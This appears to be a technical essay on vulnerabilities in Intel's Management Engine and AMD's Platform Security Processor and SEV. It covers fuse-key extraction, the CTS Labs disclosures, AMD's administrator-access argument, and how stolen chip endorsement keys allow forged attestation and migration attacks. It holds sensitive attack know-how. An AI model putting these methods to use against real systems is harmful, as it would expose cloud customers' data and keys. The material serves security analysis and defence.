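In March 2020, Positive Technologies reported that the flaw let an attacker run code with the ME's highest privileges and extract the chipset key, but that the researchers could not yet obtain the fuse encryption key. Ermolov told The Register that extracting this key was "only a matter of time" and predicted "utter chaos" afterwards, with forged hardware identities, copied films and decrypted disks. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* advised customers to stop using ME-based disk encryption or consider moving to tenth-generation or later processors.

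The researchers had demonstrated less than this, as Ermolov explained in March 2025 in Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*. The team had used CVE-2019-0090 to copy the boot ROM of a Cannon Lake machine, but never got an attack on the keys in the fuses to work, because it depended on winning a race during startup and was too unreliable.

Intel told IT Pro that an attacker would need specialised hardware and physical access (*Intel 'unable to fix' critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw*). Positive Technologies thought an attacker might not need physical access if they had already gained local access to the PC earlier in the attack, or if the manufacturer allowed remote firmware updates of internal devices such as the sensor controller. Intel's white paper partly supports this, as it lists compromised controller firmware among the possible routes.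 But it also says that VT-d, if properly configured, would still protect the main processor's memory, and that most of SGX, Intel's technology for running sensitive code in protected areas of that memory, would be unaffected.

### CVE-2021-0146 and the loss of the shared key

The researchers eventually got the fuse encryption key another way, through a flaw in Intel's low-power chips. Intel (2021) disclosed in November that someone with physical access to certain Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors could activate test or debug logic while the chip was running. The flaw, CVE-2021-0146, also scored 7.1 and affects the Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh platforms and the Atom C3000. Many of these chips are in embedded devices, and according to market research cited by Positive Technologies (2021), carmakers use one of the affected Atom series in more than 30 models.

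The hardware withholds a chip's real keys while the debug port is open, and it stops anyone from returning the chip to its locked state without a full power-off. CVE-2021-0146 let the researchers get around both protections. They opened debug access, changed some of the chip's internal settings, and then used fault injection to return the chip to its locked state with those changes still in place. The fuse hardware then released the real keys, and the altered settings let the researchers capture them. The chip's own voltage regulator produced the fault, so the attack needed no soldering or external power equipment.

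Positive Technologies warned in 2021 that the flaw made it easier to extract the root key used by Intel's firmware TPM and by EPID. It said, for example, that a thief could decrypt a stolen laptop, an employee of a device supplier could extract the ME's firmware key and install spyware that security software would miss, and a pirate could copy books from an e-reader. But the researchers had captured the keys only in encrypted form and did not yet have the fuse encryption key. Their first attack also worked only on Apollo Lake. Two Intel employees, Chandni Bhowmik and Ilya Wagner, developed one for Gemini Lake, and Positive Technologies later built its own.

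Intel released firmware updates to reduce the risk. Linux distributions can often deliver processor updates themselves, but Debian's *CVE-2021-0146* explains that this one must be in place before the processor has fully started. Owners therefore depend on their board's manufacturer for the update.

In 2025 Ermolov reported extracting the fuse encryption keys of Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, and published both. The ME keeps its fuse encryption key in a hardware store that lets firmware use a key without reading its value. Intel's developers had chosen a storage mode that left the key open to tampering once the store passed it to an encryption engine, and the researchers exploited this to work out the key. Intel had written in the 2020 white paper that the key was not meant to protect the other secrets from the boot ROM. Ermolov replied that this overlooked the risk to the shared key, and that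 the secure mode would have worked just as well.

Together with CVE-2021-0146, this let the researchers decrypt chipset keys. Ermolov believes newer chips store their fuse encryption keys in the same unsafe way. An attacker would have to run code inside the ME before exploiting this, and Ermolov did not demonstrate the attack on those chips.

Intel replied in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that it had mitigated all the flaws involved. It said the test machines lacked current firmware, write protection for the flash chip, and the hardware check against rollback. A machine with all three should protect its fuse contents from the known attacks. But it has the same fuse encryption key as a badly configured machine of its generation, and that key is now public. On Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, encryption therefore no longer protects fuse contents that someone reads directly out of the silicon, for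 example with an electron microscope.

In August 2024 a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies also announced the extraction of an SGX root key from Gemini Lake. Intel (2024) replied that the key was encrypted and that an attacker would have to break the encryption to misuse it. On 31 March 2026 a researcher from the same company announced the extraction of Gemini Lake's "Global Wrapping Key", which Intel (2026) describes as the key that decrypts a device's SGX key. Intel is not providing further mitigations for the affected chips, but it changed the information its attestation service gives about them to refer to the security advisory. Anyone who receives an SGX report from such a chip has to decide whether to trust it.

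### Whether a workaround fixes a ROM flaw

CVE-2019-0090 is still present in every affected chip, but Intel's firmware blocks the known ways to reach it. Intel classifies platforms by whether a known path to the flaw remains open. Its white paper lists one platform for driver-assistance systems as "not affected", with a footnote that the flaw exists in the silicon but has no known path for exploitation. That standard is reasonable for an owner deciding whether a machine is safe to use today, but it depends on the list of known paths being complete, and that list has already grown. In March 2020 Positive Technologies objected that Intel's patch closed only the route through the sensor controller. By June Intel had documented another, CVE-2020-0566, in which someone with physical access to an Apollo Lake or Gemini Lake machine could reach the ME's memory through a USB debugging interface. Intel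 had to issue a firmware change for that route as well.

The workaround is also firmware, so an attacker may be able to remove it by rolling back to an earlier version. Intel's white paper excludes from its assurances an attacker who physically reinstalls a version vulnerable to SA-00086. Intel's *IPAS* (2020), the accompanying post, accepted that physical attacks might still be possible on machines without the hardware rollback check, but added that Intel knew of no real-world exploits.

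CVE-2019-0090 is probably closed to an attacker who has only administrator rights if the machine is up to date and went through End of Manufacturing. Skylake laptops lack the rollback check, so a thief with a flash programmer can remove the workaround, although the attack would still be hard to carry out. On a Cannon Point machine with the rollback check switched on, the thief would have to find a new method.

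The same thief could also bring back SA-00086 on the Skylake laptop, so a patchable flaw doesn't always stay patched. The two kinds of flaw differ more in what Intel can do after keys leak. After SA-00086, Intel raised the firmware's SVN, and the boot ROM derived new keys that the old firmware could not compute. An attacker who has the chipset key can compute the new keys too, whatever the SVN. Intel concedes in its white paper that it can no longer replace attestation keys securely once the boot ROM is compromised. An owner whose chipset key has leaked would have to replace the chip.

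## The 2018 AMD disclosures and the question of administrator access

In 2018, researchers reported a series of flaws in the PSP and in a chipset for AMD desktops. Exploiting them generally required administrator access, and AMD replied that an administrator can do almost anything anyway. Intel made a similar argument in 2020, when it played down its boot ROM flaw by saying that an attacker would need physical access. AMD's argument holds only for machines whose security processor doesn't have to keep out administrators.

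### The overflow in AMD's firmware TPM

Cfir Cohen, of Google's cloud security team, examined the PSP's firmware TPM. Most TPM makers build on reference code from the industry group that publishes the TPM standard, so Cohen concentrated on where AMD's code differed. *AMD PSP fTPM Remote Code Execution* (Cohen, 2018) describes a stack overflow in the function that checks the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. Each field in the certificate includes its own length, and the function copied the fields onto the stack without checking that they would fit.

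Intel's BUP module had the same kind of mistake, but the ME used stack cookies and blocked execution of anything stored on the stack. As far as Cohen knew, the PSP did neither, and it didn't randomise its memory layout. Cohen had no AMD machine to test, so he ran the function in an emulator, where an oversized certificate gave full control over which instruction ran next.

The phrase "remote code execution" in the title caused some alarm. Firmware Security's *a bit more on AMD PSP vuln* reproduces a later message in which Cohen explained that "remote" meant running code on the TPM component and that an attacker still needed local access to the host. AMD and outside experts disagreed about how much access was needed. AMD told The Register's *Security hole in AMD CPUs' hidden secure processor revealed ahead of patches* (2018) that an attacker would first need access to the motherboard and then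 have to modify the flash chip. Dino Dai Zovi, co-founder of the security company Capsule8, said in the same article that privileged access to the host would also be enough, because the attacker only had to write the certificate into the TPM's storage. If Dai Zovi was right, malware with administrator rights could have reached keys that a TPM withholds from administrators.

AMD received Cohen's report on 28 September 2017 and had a fix ready by 7 December. Cohen published on 3 January 2018, after the 90 days that researchers usually allow, but computer manufacturers had not yet delivered the fix.

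### What CTS Labs found

CTS Labs, an Israeli security company founded in 2017, sent AMD its findings on 12 March 2018 and published a white paper on 13 flaws the next day, giving AMD less than a day's notice. The table below draws on Cutress's *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice* (2018) and on AMD's assessment, which appears in ServeTheHome's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits Requiring Admin Access*.

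| Class | Where the flaws were | Platforms | What an attacker gained | Access required | Survives a reboot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masterkey (3 variants) | PSP: checks on its firmware | EPYC and Ryzen, possibly Ryzen Pro and Mobile | Code execution on the PSP; the power to disable the firmware TPM or SEV | Administrator, plus a BIOS update and a reboot | Yes |
| Ryzenfall (4 variants) | PSP: operating system and command interface | Ryzen, with some variants on Ryzen Pro and Mobile | Access to protected memory; in one variant, code execution on the PSP | Administrator, using a signed driver | No |
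| Fallout (3 variants) | PSP: bootloader | EPYC | Access to protected memory | Administrator, using a signed driver | No |
| Chimera (2 variants) | Promontory chipset | Ryzen and Ryzen Pro desktops | Code execution on the chipset's own processor | Administrator, using a signed driver | No |

These variants add up to 12. AMD's assessment lists one more, a "PSP Privilege Escalation", together with Masterkey.

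Masterkey was the most serious flaw for anyone relying on secure boot. An administrator can usually install a new BIOS image from within the operating system, and Masterkey allowed that image to include altered PSP firmware that bypassed the signature checks. CTS Labs exploited two variants on EPYC and Ryzen machines and had not tried the third. In Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018), Tod Beardsley of the security company Rapid7 objected that an unauthorised BIOS update is itself an attack that other controls usually stop. He was right, but the PSP checks signatures because those controls sometimes fail.

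Ryzenfall exposed memory that the main processor protects even from its own operating system. System Management Mode has one such region. Windows can create another, called VTL-1, where a feature named Credential Guard stores login secrets so that an intruder on one office PC can't use them to enter others. The PSP can reach both regions, and Ryzenfall let malware on the main processor reach them through the PSP. This made the PSP a confused deputy, a privileged component that a less privileged attacker tricks into misusing its access.

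The effect was narrower than CTS Labs' wording suggested. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) found that an attacker using Ryzenfall-1 can choose which protected address the PSP overwrites but not what it writes there, and can change only a small amount of data. Ryzenfall-3 lets the attacker read from an address of their choice. Both require kernel privileges. Fallout, a weakness in the PSP's bootloader, gave similar access on EPYC servers.

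Chimera affected AMD's Promontory chipset, not the PSP. The chipset, which the Taiwanese company ASMedia designed for AMD, connects the main processor to USB devices, disks and the network, and can read and write main memory directly. Malicious code on it could therefore spy on those devices or attack the operating system. CTS Labs said the chipset contained two sets of manufacturer "backdoors", one in firmware and the other in the circuits, where no update could remove it. AMD used more neutral wording, describing a malicious driver that "exposes certain Promontory functions". Neither AMD's assessment nor the outside reviews established that anybody put the access there on purpose, as "backdoor" implies.

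### The publication and the bets against AMD

The white paper left out the technical details, which CTS Labs had given to AMD, a few security companies and US regulators. CTS Labs' chief financial officer, Yaron Luk-Zilberman, said the company did not intend ever to publish them. He called the release a "public interest disclosure", and the company argued that AMD could not have fixed the flaws in the usual period anyway.

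CTS Labs had registered the website amdflaws.com on 22 February, almost three weeks before it contacted AMD, and had hired a public relations firm. It stated in a disclaimer in its report that it might have an economic interest in the shares of the companies it wrote about. Less than an hour after the report appeared, the firm Viceroy Research published what it called an obituary for AMD that valued the company at $0.00 and predicted bankruptcy. Viceroy hoped to profit from a fall in the share price. According to SecurityWeek's *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers*, Viceroy claimed to have received the report from an anonymous tipster, and both firms denied any connection to each other.

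Others may also have known about the disclosure in advance. Chatterjee (2018) reported figures from the analytics firm S3 Partners showing that short selling of AMD shares, a bet that their price will fall, rose by about 15 million shares two days before publication. CTS Labs had also shared its findings with some paying clients. Tom's Hardware (2018) concluded that Viceroy seemed at least to have known when CTS Labs would publish. None of this proves that the two firms worked together. AMD's shares closed higher on the day of publication, so anyone who sold on the news did badly that day.

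The financial interests involved were a good reason to distrust CTS Labs' claims about severity, but they had no bearing on whether the flaws existed. The consultancy Trail of Bits had already checked that for a fee of $16,000. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, had expected to review one bug as a favour and asked for payment when he found there were 13. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the exploit code worked on the hardware it tested. It attributes the flaws to simple programming errors, unclear security boundaries and too little testing, and reports no immediate risk for most users. Trail of Bits had advised CTS Labs to disclose the flaws through a CERT, an organisation that coordinates such reports with vendors.

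Check Point Research, which wasn't paid for its review, confirmed the two Ryzenfall variants it examined, although it called the manner of publication "very irresponsible". It had received only PC hardware, so its review didn't cover Fallout or the EPYC side of Masterkey.

On 20 March, AMD confirmed the flaws and promised firmware updates within weeks, with no loss of performance, though for Chimera it said only that it was working with the chipset's designer. CTS Labs predicted in *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities* that owners would wait months, because computer manufacturers must test each update after AMD does. In a later statement, reprinted in Overclock3D's *AMD ships CTS Labs vulnerability patches to ecosystem partners*, AMD said it had sent its partners all the EPYC fixes and the Chimera fixes within about 30 days of CTS Labs' message. The partners were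 still testing them, and fixes for the remaining products were yet to come. AMD had met its own estimate for these products, but CTS Labs was closer on how long owners would wait. A normal notice period would have let AMD do much of this work before the public heard of the flaws.

### The argument from administrator access

Cutress (2018), in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*, reproduces the statement in which Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, explained why the flaws were less alarming than they sounded. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

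1. Exploiting any of these flaws requires administrator access.
2. An administrator already has unrestricted access to the machine.
3. A flaw matters only if it gives attackers something they don't already have.
4. These flaws therefore matter little.

The evidence supports the first premise. Trail of Bits found that every exploit needed administrator rights. CTS Labs agreed, and added in a clarification published by TechPowerUp that an attacker did not need physical access.

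The third premise is a sensible test if "something" includes more time on the machine and better concealment. An intruder who reaches the PSP's firmware can stay hidden on the machine after the owner reinstalls the operating system. The consultant David Kanter compared the flaws to letting a burglar who is already in the house install video cameras.

The second premise is the weak one. CTS Labs asked why AMD had built the Secure Processor if administrators could already reach everything. It pointed to a 2016 lecture in which AMD's security architect, David Kaplan, presented SEV as protection against rogue cloud administrators. CTS Labs had an interest in making this argument, but the point doesn't depend on CTS Labs, since Trail of Bits also notes that TPMs, Credential Guard and virtualisation can withhold data even from an administrator.

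Papermaster's statement also named Credential Guard among the controls that prevent attackers from becoming administrators. But Ryzenfall can defeat Credential Guard. An intruder with administrator rights on one office PC could use Ryzenfall to steal login secrets from it, then use those secrets to access other PCs.

AMD's argument is strongest for a home PC. An attacker with administrator rights can already read the owner's files, record passwords as they are typed and encrypt the disk for ransom. Reaching the PSP also lets the attacker hide, attack keys in the TPM and, with Masterkey, survive a reinstallation, but few criminals would need any of that to steal from a household. The flaws also don't help an outsider get into the PC in the first place. Tenable points out that a script on a web page could exploit Spectre, a 2018 processor flaw. The risk is slightly higher for the owner of a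 second-hand PC, because a previous administrator could have left malicious code in the firmware.

A customer who rents a virtual machine is an administrator only inside it. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Responds To CPU Security Flaw Report* quotes an interview in which CTS Labs conceded that the flaws it disclosed do not help such a customer very much. The risk is greater where a company rents out whole physical servers, because the customer is then the administrator of the host and could leave altered firmware for the next customer. The Windows security expert Alex Ionescu warned that administrator access and persistence were real threats on shared cloud infrastructure.

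The administrator-access argument fails for customers who rely on SEV, because the cloud provider's administrators are the people SEV is meant to keep out. A customer may reasonably trust those administrators, but then has little need for SEV. Host-level attacks on SEV have continued. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports without physical access.

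Sometimes the person with full control of a machine has to prove something about it to someone else. A film distributor may want to know that a customer's PC won't copy the film, and a regulator might one day want proof of what a company is running on its AI accelerators. In these cases, the owner may have a motive to cheat, and the need for administrator access is no obstacle because the owner is the administrator and can install any BIOS image. With a flaw like Masterkey, the owner could replace the firmware that is supposed to report on them.

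Severity scores can mislead when the potential attacker is the machine's owner, because the standard scoring method lowers the score of flaws that require high privileges or physical access, and the owner has both. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places one physical attack, reported by academic researchers, outside the SEV-SNP threat model, although AMD released mitigations in December 2025. That exclusion may suit a cloud customer, but it leaves a regulator with no assurance against an owner who is willing to open the case.

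### AMD's bulletins of February 2026

AMD still stresses administrator access when it describes new flaws. TechRadar's *AMD confirms processor security flaws after Asus patch slips out early* reports that it did so for a later microcode flaw. AMD's bulletins of 10 February 2026 show where it now considers this argument sufficient. For desktop, laptop and embedded processors, AMD (2026) lists three flaws in the PSP's bootloader and one in an on-chip debug interface.

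| Flaw | Access, according to AMD | Possible consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29951: buffer overflow in the bootloader | Local, low privileges | Arbitrary code execution | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-48515: memory overwrite in the bootloader | Physical, high privileges, able to update the flash chip | Arbitrary code execution | 5.4 |
| CVE-2025-29949: out-of-bounds write in the bootloader's legacy recovery mode | Local, low privileges | Denial of service | 4.8 |
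| CVE-2025-52533: improper access control in the debug interface | Network, high privileges | Loss of confidentiality or integrity | 8.7 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29951* (2026) classes the first of these as a stack-based overflow, the type Cohen found in the firmware TPM eight years earlier. The flaw affects older chips, such as the Athlon 3000 laptop series and several embedded Ryzen models, for which AMD released fixes between October and December 2025. Two of the bootloader flaws nominally require only an ordinary user account, which is less access than any flaw in the CTS Labs report required. In practice the difference may be small, because the bootloader finishes much of its work before anyone can log in. An attacker would probably have to alter what it reads from flash, and an ordinary account rarely allows that.

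The firmware TPM has also had new flaws, this time in the shared reference code that Cohen had skipped. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a leak that a local attacker with elevated privileges could use to obtain a credential. According to TechSpot, this leak and a related timing flaw could let an attacker falsify the TPM's attestation keys. The attacker needs much the same access as in 2018, and relying on that requirement is again a problem because the recipient of a TPM report often wants protection from the machine's administrator.

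The debug flaw has the highest score of the four, and AMD has fixed it the least consistently. AMD's fix for most Ryzen chips was to change its key server, which now rejects signing requests in which a supposedly random number is zero. It plans no fix for many embedded Ryzen chips. In its server bulletin, AMD (2026) says that it fixed the flaw on Milan in January 2025 but will not fix it on the two earlier EPYC generations, Naples and Rome. According to a footnote, these chips lack SEV-SNP, so opening the debug interface gives attackers no more than the attack already requires, which is control of the host's kernel and administrator access to its remote-maintenance controller.

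AMD made the same argument in 2018, but now confines it to chips without SEV-SNP. The same bulletin lists 11 flaws with fixes in the SEV firmware, all of which affect SEV-SNP and require high privileges. Several descriptions name a malicious hypervisor as the attacker. By fixing flaws that only someone with control of the host could exploit, AMD in effect accepted CTS Labs' objection for its newer servers.

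The footnote is harder to reconcile with the original SEV, which Naples and Rome do support and which AMD also presented as a defence against cloud administrators. Leaving the debug interface open makes sense only if SEV on those chips no longer keeps out a determined administrator. AMD had reason to think so from 2019, when researchers extracted SEV keys from Naples processors.

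## Extraction of AMD SEV keys in 2019 and forged attestation

In 2019 Buhren and colleagues extracted the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) from three Naples processors. AMD had already fixed the firmware flaws they used, but the CEK stays the same for the life of the chip, so anyone who copies one can keep impersonating a genuine SEV machine after the patch.

### How a customer decides to trust an SEV machine

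A customer who starts an encrypted virtual machine usually has to send it a secret, such as the key to its encrypted disk. The hypervisor carries all the messages, so the customer needs an encrypted channel that ends inside the PSP. The SEV firmware, the part of the PSP's firmware that manages encrypted virtual machines, sets up this channel with one key, and a chain of four more keys connects that key to AMD. AMD's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization API* (2020) defines them as follows:

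| Key | Where it comes from | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Diffie-Hellman key (PDH) | The SEV firmware generates it at random | Sets up the encrypted channel | As long as the server belongs to one cloud |
| Platform Endorsement Key (PEK) | The SEV firmware generates it at random | Signs the PDH | As long as the server belongs to one cloud |
| Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) | The SEV firmware computes it from a secret in the chip's fuses | Signs the PEK | The life of the chip |
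| AMD SEV Signing Key (ASK) | AMD holds it | Signs the CEK | The life of the product line |
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | AMD holds it | Signs the ASK | The life of the product line |

The cloud company can also sign the PEK with its own key to show who owns the server, but only the CEK's signature shows that the server contains a genuine AMD chip.

Before handing over a secret, the customer goes through these steps:

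1. The cloud company sends the customer the server's PDH and PEK certificates and the chip's ID.
2. The customer uses the ID to download the CEK's certificate from AMD, and also obtains the ASK and the ARK.
3. The customer checks four signatures: the ARK's on the ASK, the ASK's on the CEK, the CEK's on the PEK, and the PEK's on the PDH.
4. The customer combines the PDH with a key of their own to compute a shared secret, which the holder of the PDH's private half can compute too. This is called a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The customer then chooses two transport keys, one to encrypt messages and one to detect tampering, and sends them encrypted under the shared secret.
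5. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine. The SEV firmware encrypts its memory and returns a hash of the initial contents, protected with the transport keys.
6. If the hash is the expected one, the customer sends the disk key through the channel.

The customer uploads the virtual machine unencrypted, so it must not contain anything confidential before step 6. The customer also supplies a policy for the SEV firmware to enforce. The policy can forbid debugging, forbid moving the virtual machine to another server, or set a minimum firmware version.

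No AMD key signs the hash in step 5, though AMD added a command for a separate attestation report in 2020. The customer trusts the hash because only a genuine PSP should know the transport keys, and trusts that the PSP is genuine because of the signatures in step 3. If the private half of a CEK leaks, those signatures no longer prove that the PSP is genuine.

### From a firmware flaw to the CEK

Buhren and colleagues found the PSP's firmware in an undocumented area of the BIOS updates for EPYC servers. They focused on the SEV firmware and on the second-stage bootloader, which they call the PSP OS. The PSP OS runs with full privileges on the PSP, and the SEV firmware runs on top of it with fewer. The researchers wrote and published PSPTool, which lists and extracts the firmware's components.

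Their analysis showed that the SEV firmware requests a 32-byte fuse secret from the PSP OS and derives the CEK from it with a key derivation function. Updatable firmware could therefore reach the chip's root secret, so an attacker who controlled the SEV firmware on Naples didn't need a flaw in the boot ROM. Intel's boot ROM, by comparison, locks the fuses and erases the chipset key before any updatable firmware runs.

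The researchers gained this control through a flaw in how the PSP OS checks signatures. They withheld the details from the paper but explained them that December in a 36C3 conference talk, *Uncover Understand Own*. The boot ROM verifies AMD's public key and leaves a copy in the PSP's memory, where the PSP OS uses it to check other firmware. The PSP OS then copies a table of contents from the flash chip into the same area of memory. AMD signs the firmware files but not this table. The PSP OS checked the table's length but didn't count the entries already in memory, so an overlong table could replace AMD's public key with the attacker's. The PSP would then accept firmware the attacker had signed. A second flaw, a missing length check, let the researchers take over the PSP OS as well.

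As with Intel's BUP module, the attacker left the signed code alone and changed unsigned data that the code handled carelessly.

Buhren and colleagues used the flaw to load an altered SEV firmware that could read and write any of the PSP's memory, and with it they copied the CEKs of three EPYC processors. To prove this without releasing a key, they signed the title of their paper with one of the CEKs, which only someone with the private key could do. They put the signature online with the matching AMD certificates and instructions for checking it with OpenSSL, a common cryptography program.

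### Old firmware on patched servers

AMD had fixed these flaws before the researchers found them. Buhren thought CTS Labs might have discovered the same ones, but CTS Labs had published too little detail to confirm it.

The fix didn't prevent the extraction because Naples has no protection against rollback. An attacker can install an old version of the PSP OS on a fully updated server, copy the CEK, and then restore the current version. Restoring it doesn't change the CEK, so the attacker's copy still matches.

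### What an attacker can do with a CEK

The researchers first considered a cloud company that charges for SEV without providing it. The company would have a financial motive, since hypervisors often save memory by keeping one copy of any page that several virtual machines share. They can't do this under SEV, which encrypts each machine's memory with its own key and so makes identical pages look different.

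To fake SEV, the company needs one CEK and the ID of the chip it came from. It generates a PEK and signs it with the stolen CEK, then generates a PDH and signs it with the PEK. It sends these to the customer with the chip's ID. The customer downloads the real certificate for that chip from AMD, and all four signatures are valid. But the company knows the private half of the PDH, so it can decrypt the customer's transport keys. It hashes the customer's virtual machine to get the value the customer expects, and protects the hash with the transport keys. The virtual machine then runs unencrypted on any server the company chooses, even one without SEV, and the customer cannot tell.

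The same forgery also gives the attacker the customer's disk key. When the key arrives in step 6, the attacker decrypts it with the transport keys and can then decrypt the disk. A company that only wants to save memory passes the key on so that the virtual machine starts normally, but a thief could read the disk without passing the key on.

The migration attack works on a virtual machine that is already running on a genuine, fully patched SEV server. Cloud companies regularly move virtual machines between servers. The SEV firmware on the first server checks the certificates of the second, agrees on transport keys with it, and exports the memory encrypted under those keys. An administrator with a stolen CEK can forge certificates for a second server that doesn't exist. The firmware accepts them and exports the memory, which the administrator can then decrypt. The researchers have published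 a proof of concept for this attack.

A customer can block the migration attack with a policy that forbids moving the virtual machine, but then the cloud company can't move it when the server has a problem. For this reason, the researchers thought most customers would allow migration. AMD also offers a setting that limits migration to servers with the same owner. That should stop a rogue administrator who can't get the cloud company's signing key, but it doesn't protect against the cloud company itself.

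The last attack, the debug override, doesn't need a stolen key. SEV has debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor, and the SEV firmware is supposed to block them unless the customer's policy allows debugging. The researchers installed altered SEV firmware that ignored the policy, and used it to read encrypted memory as plain text. This attack requires changing the firmware on the server that runs the customer's virtual machine, after reinstalling an old PSP OS if the server is up to date. The customer's checks in step 3 don't reveal the change, because the CEK doesn't depend on the firmware version and the altered firmware can still use the real CEK.

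### Why one key was enough

All of these attacks except the debug override work with the CEK of any Naples chip. A CEK's certificate proves that AMD made a chip with that key, but not that the customer is dealing with that chip, and the customer learns the chip's ID from the cloud company, which is the party under suspicion. In the migration attack, the firmware on the customer's server has no flaw. It releases the memory because it follows AMD's protocol, which treats every holder of a certified CEK as a genuine SEV machine.

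This also makes the need for physical access less reassuring. Buhren said in the talk that everything the team did required access to the device, and that the flaws would not be much of a worry on a personal laptop. On some servers an administrator can do it remotely, but the difference hardly matters for stealing a CEK, because an attacker needs access to only one Naples server, once, and can buy one. A data centre's customers are still at risk even if its servers are behind locked doors and have the latest firmware installed.

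### The 2019 flaw that exposed the PDH

Cohen had broken SEV's key exchange a few months earlier without touching the flash chip. *AMD-SEV* (Cohen, 2019) describes a flaw, CVE-2019-9836, that let a malicious hypervisor work out the private half of the PDH by sending commands to the SEV firmware. Cohen had also found the 2018 overflow in AMD's firmware TPM.

The PDH uses elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a public key is a point on a curve of the form

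y² = x³ + ax + b,

and a private key is a large number *k*. In the key exchange, the PSP receives the customer's point *B* and computes *kB*, which means adding *B* to itself *k* times under a special rule for adding points. On the official curves, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to *k*.

The usual rule for adding points doesn't involve *b*. If an attacker sends a point from a curve with a different *b*, the PSP can still do the calculation, but the official curve's security no longer applies. The attacker picks a point with a small prime order *r*, so adding it to itself repeatedly produces only *r* different results. The PSP's answer depends only on the remainder when *k* is divided by *r*, and the attacker can find this remainder by trying every possibility.

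The attacker learns a little about *k* from each such point and repeats the process with other primes until only one number fits all the remainders. For example, if *k* is less than 15 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. The real key is far larger, but the method is the same.

AMD's SEV firmware did not check that the point it received was on the right elliptic curve. Cohen reported the flaw on 19 February 2019, and AMD released firmware that added the check on 4 June. The flaw affected Naples servers running SEV firmware version 0.17 up to build 11, and Cohen confirmed that build 22 fixed it.

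An attacker with the PDH's private half can decrypt the transport keys and the customer's launch secret, just as with a forged PDH. But a leaked PDH should be easier to recover from, because the SEV firmware can generate a new one at any time. The attacker can also use it to impersonate only the server it came from, whereas a stolen CEK would let them create as many PEKs and PDHs as they like.

In practice, the recovery was incomplete. Cohen warned that certificates for PDHs generated on vulnerable systems remained valid after the fix, which might leave SEV open to a migration attack. It was also unclear in June whether an attacker could reinstall the vulnerable firmware. In August, Buhren and colleagues showed that this was possible on Naples.

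### Whether revocation could have helped

AMD had several ways to withdraw trust from something in this chain, but none of them would have solved the problem.

One fix was to stop the flawed versions of the PSP OS from starting. AMD told the researchers that an update could do this by changing a fuse setting so that the PSP requires firmware signed with a different key. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found that even the latest releases used the same key as the flawed versions, so AMD had apparently not made the change. If it had, servers that received the update would have been safe from the debug override. But a customer can't verify that a server has switched keys, and any CEK copied before the switch would still work. A dishonest cloud company could also keep one server without the update and extract a CEK from it.

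Setting a minimum firmware version in the policy doesn't protect the customer either. The SEV firmware itself enforces that minimum, so altered firmware can report whatever version the policy requires.

Buhren and colleagues gave AMD the CEKs they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates. Two years later, Buhren and Krachenfels wrote that revoking a CEK was impossible. AMD could presumably stop its server from providing the certificate for a CEK it knows is stolen, and a customer who downloads the certificate for every launch would then notice. However, this would probably not stop the migration attack, because the hypervisor supplies the certificates in that attack. The attacker could use a saved copy, and AMD's signature on it would still be valid.

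AMD would also have had to know which keys had leaked. The researchers reported theirs, but any other owner of a Naples server could copy its CEK without reporting it. To be safe, AMD would have had to revoke the CEK of every Naples chip. It could not have issued new ones, because each chip computes its CEK from a secret fixed in its fuses, so SEV would have stopped working on Naples. Intel was in a better position after SA-00086 because its machines could obtain replacement attestation keys.

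AMD publishes a certificate revocation list for SEV-SNP. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a verifier that checks an attestation report's whole certificate chain against the list for the server's processor line. Such a list makes revocation practical, but it can't include a stolen key if nobody has reported the theft.

### The proposed redesign

Researchers had already found many flaws in the PSP's firmware and in Intel's ME, so Buhren and colleagues assumed that the PSP's firmware would continue to have them. They proposed making the CEK depend on the firmware version so that AMD could restore trust by fixing the firmware.

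On Naples, the calculation is

CEK = KDF(*S*<sub>OTP</sub>),

where KDF is the key derivation function and *S*<sub>OTP</sub> is the secret in the fuses. The researchers proposed three steps instead:

*S*<sub>PSP</sub> = KDF(version of the PSP OS, *S*<sub>OTP</sub>)

*S*<sub>CEK</sub> = KDF(version of the SEV firmware, *S*<sub>PSP</sub>)

CEK = KDF(*S*<sub>CEK</sub>)

The boot ROM reads the fuse secret, calculates *S*<sub>PSP</sub> and passes only that on. The hardware then blocks further reads of the fuses. The PSP OS calculates *S*<sub>CEK</sub> and passes it to the SEV firmware, which calculates the CEK. An attacker who takes over an old PSP OS gets the *S*<sub>PSP</sub> for that version but can't derive the fuse secret from it, and so can't calculate the CEK that the same chip would have with newer firmware.

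Each chip would then have many CEKs, and AMD's server would issue a separate certificate for each combination of versions. A customer would ask for the certificate that matches the current firmware. If the cloud company used a CEK from an older version, the signature check in step 3 would fail. The researchers suggested that AMD could also refuse to issue certificates for versions with known flaws.

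This would defeat all the attacks described above, as long as nobody can extract the CEK from the current firmware. A company faking SEV would have only an outdated CEK. A server with a debug override would be running an old PSP OS, so it couldn't produce the CEK the customer expects. For migration, the researchers wanted the customer's policy to include minimum versions of both components, and the first server would check these against the versions in the second server's CEK certificate. An attacker could still reinstall old firmware, but the customer would then refuse to send the server a secret.

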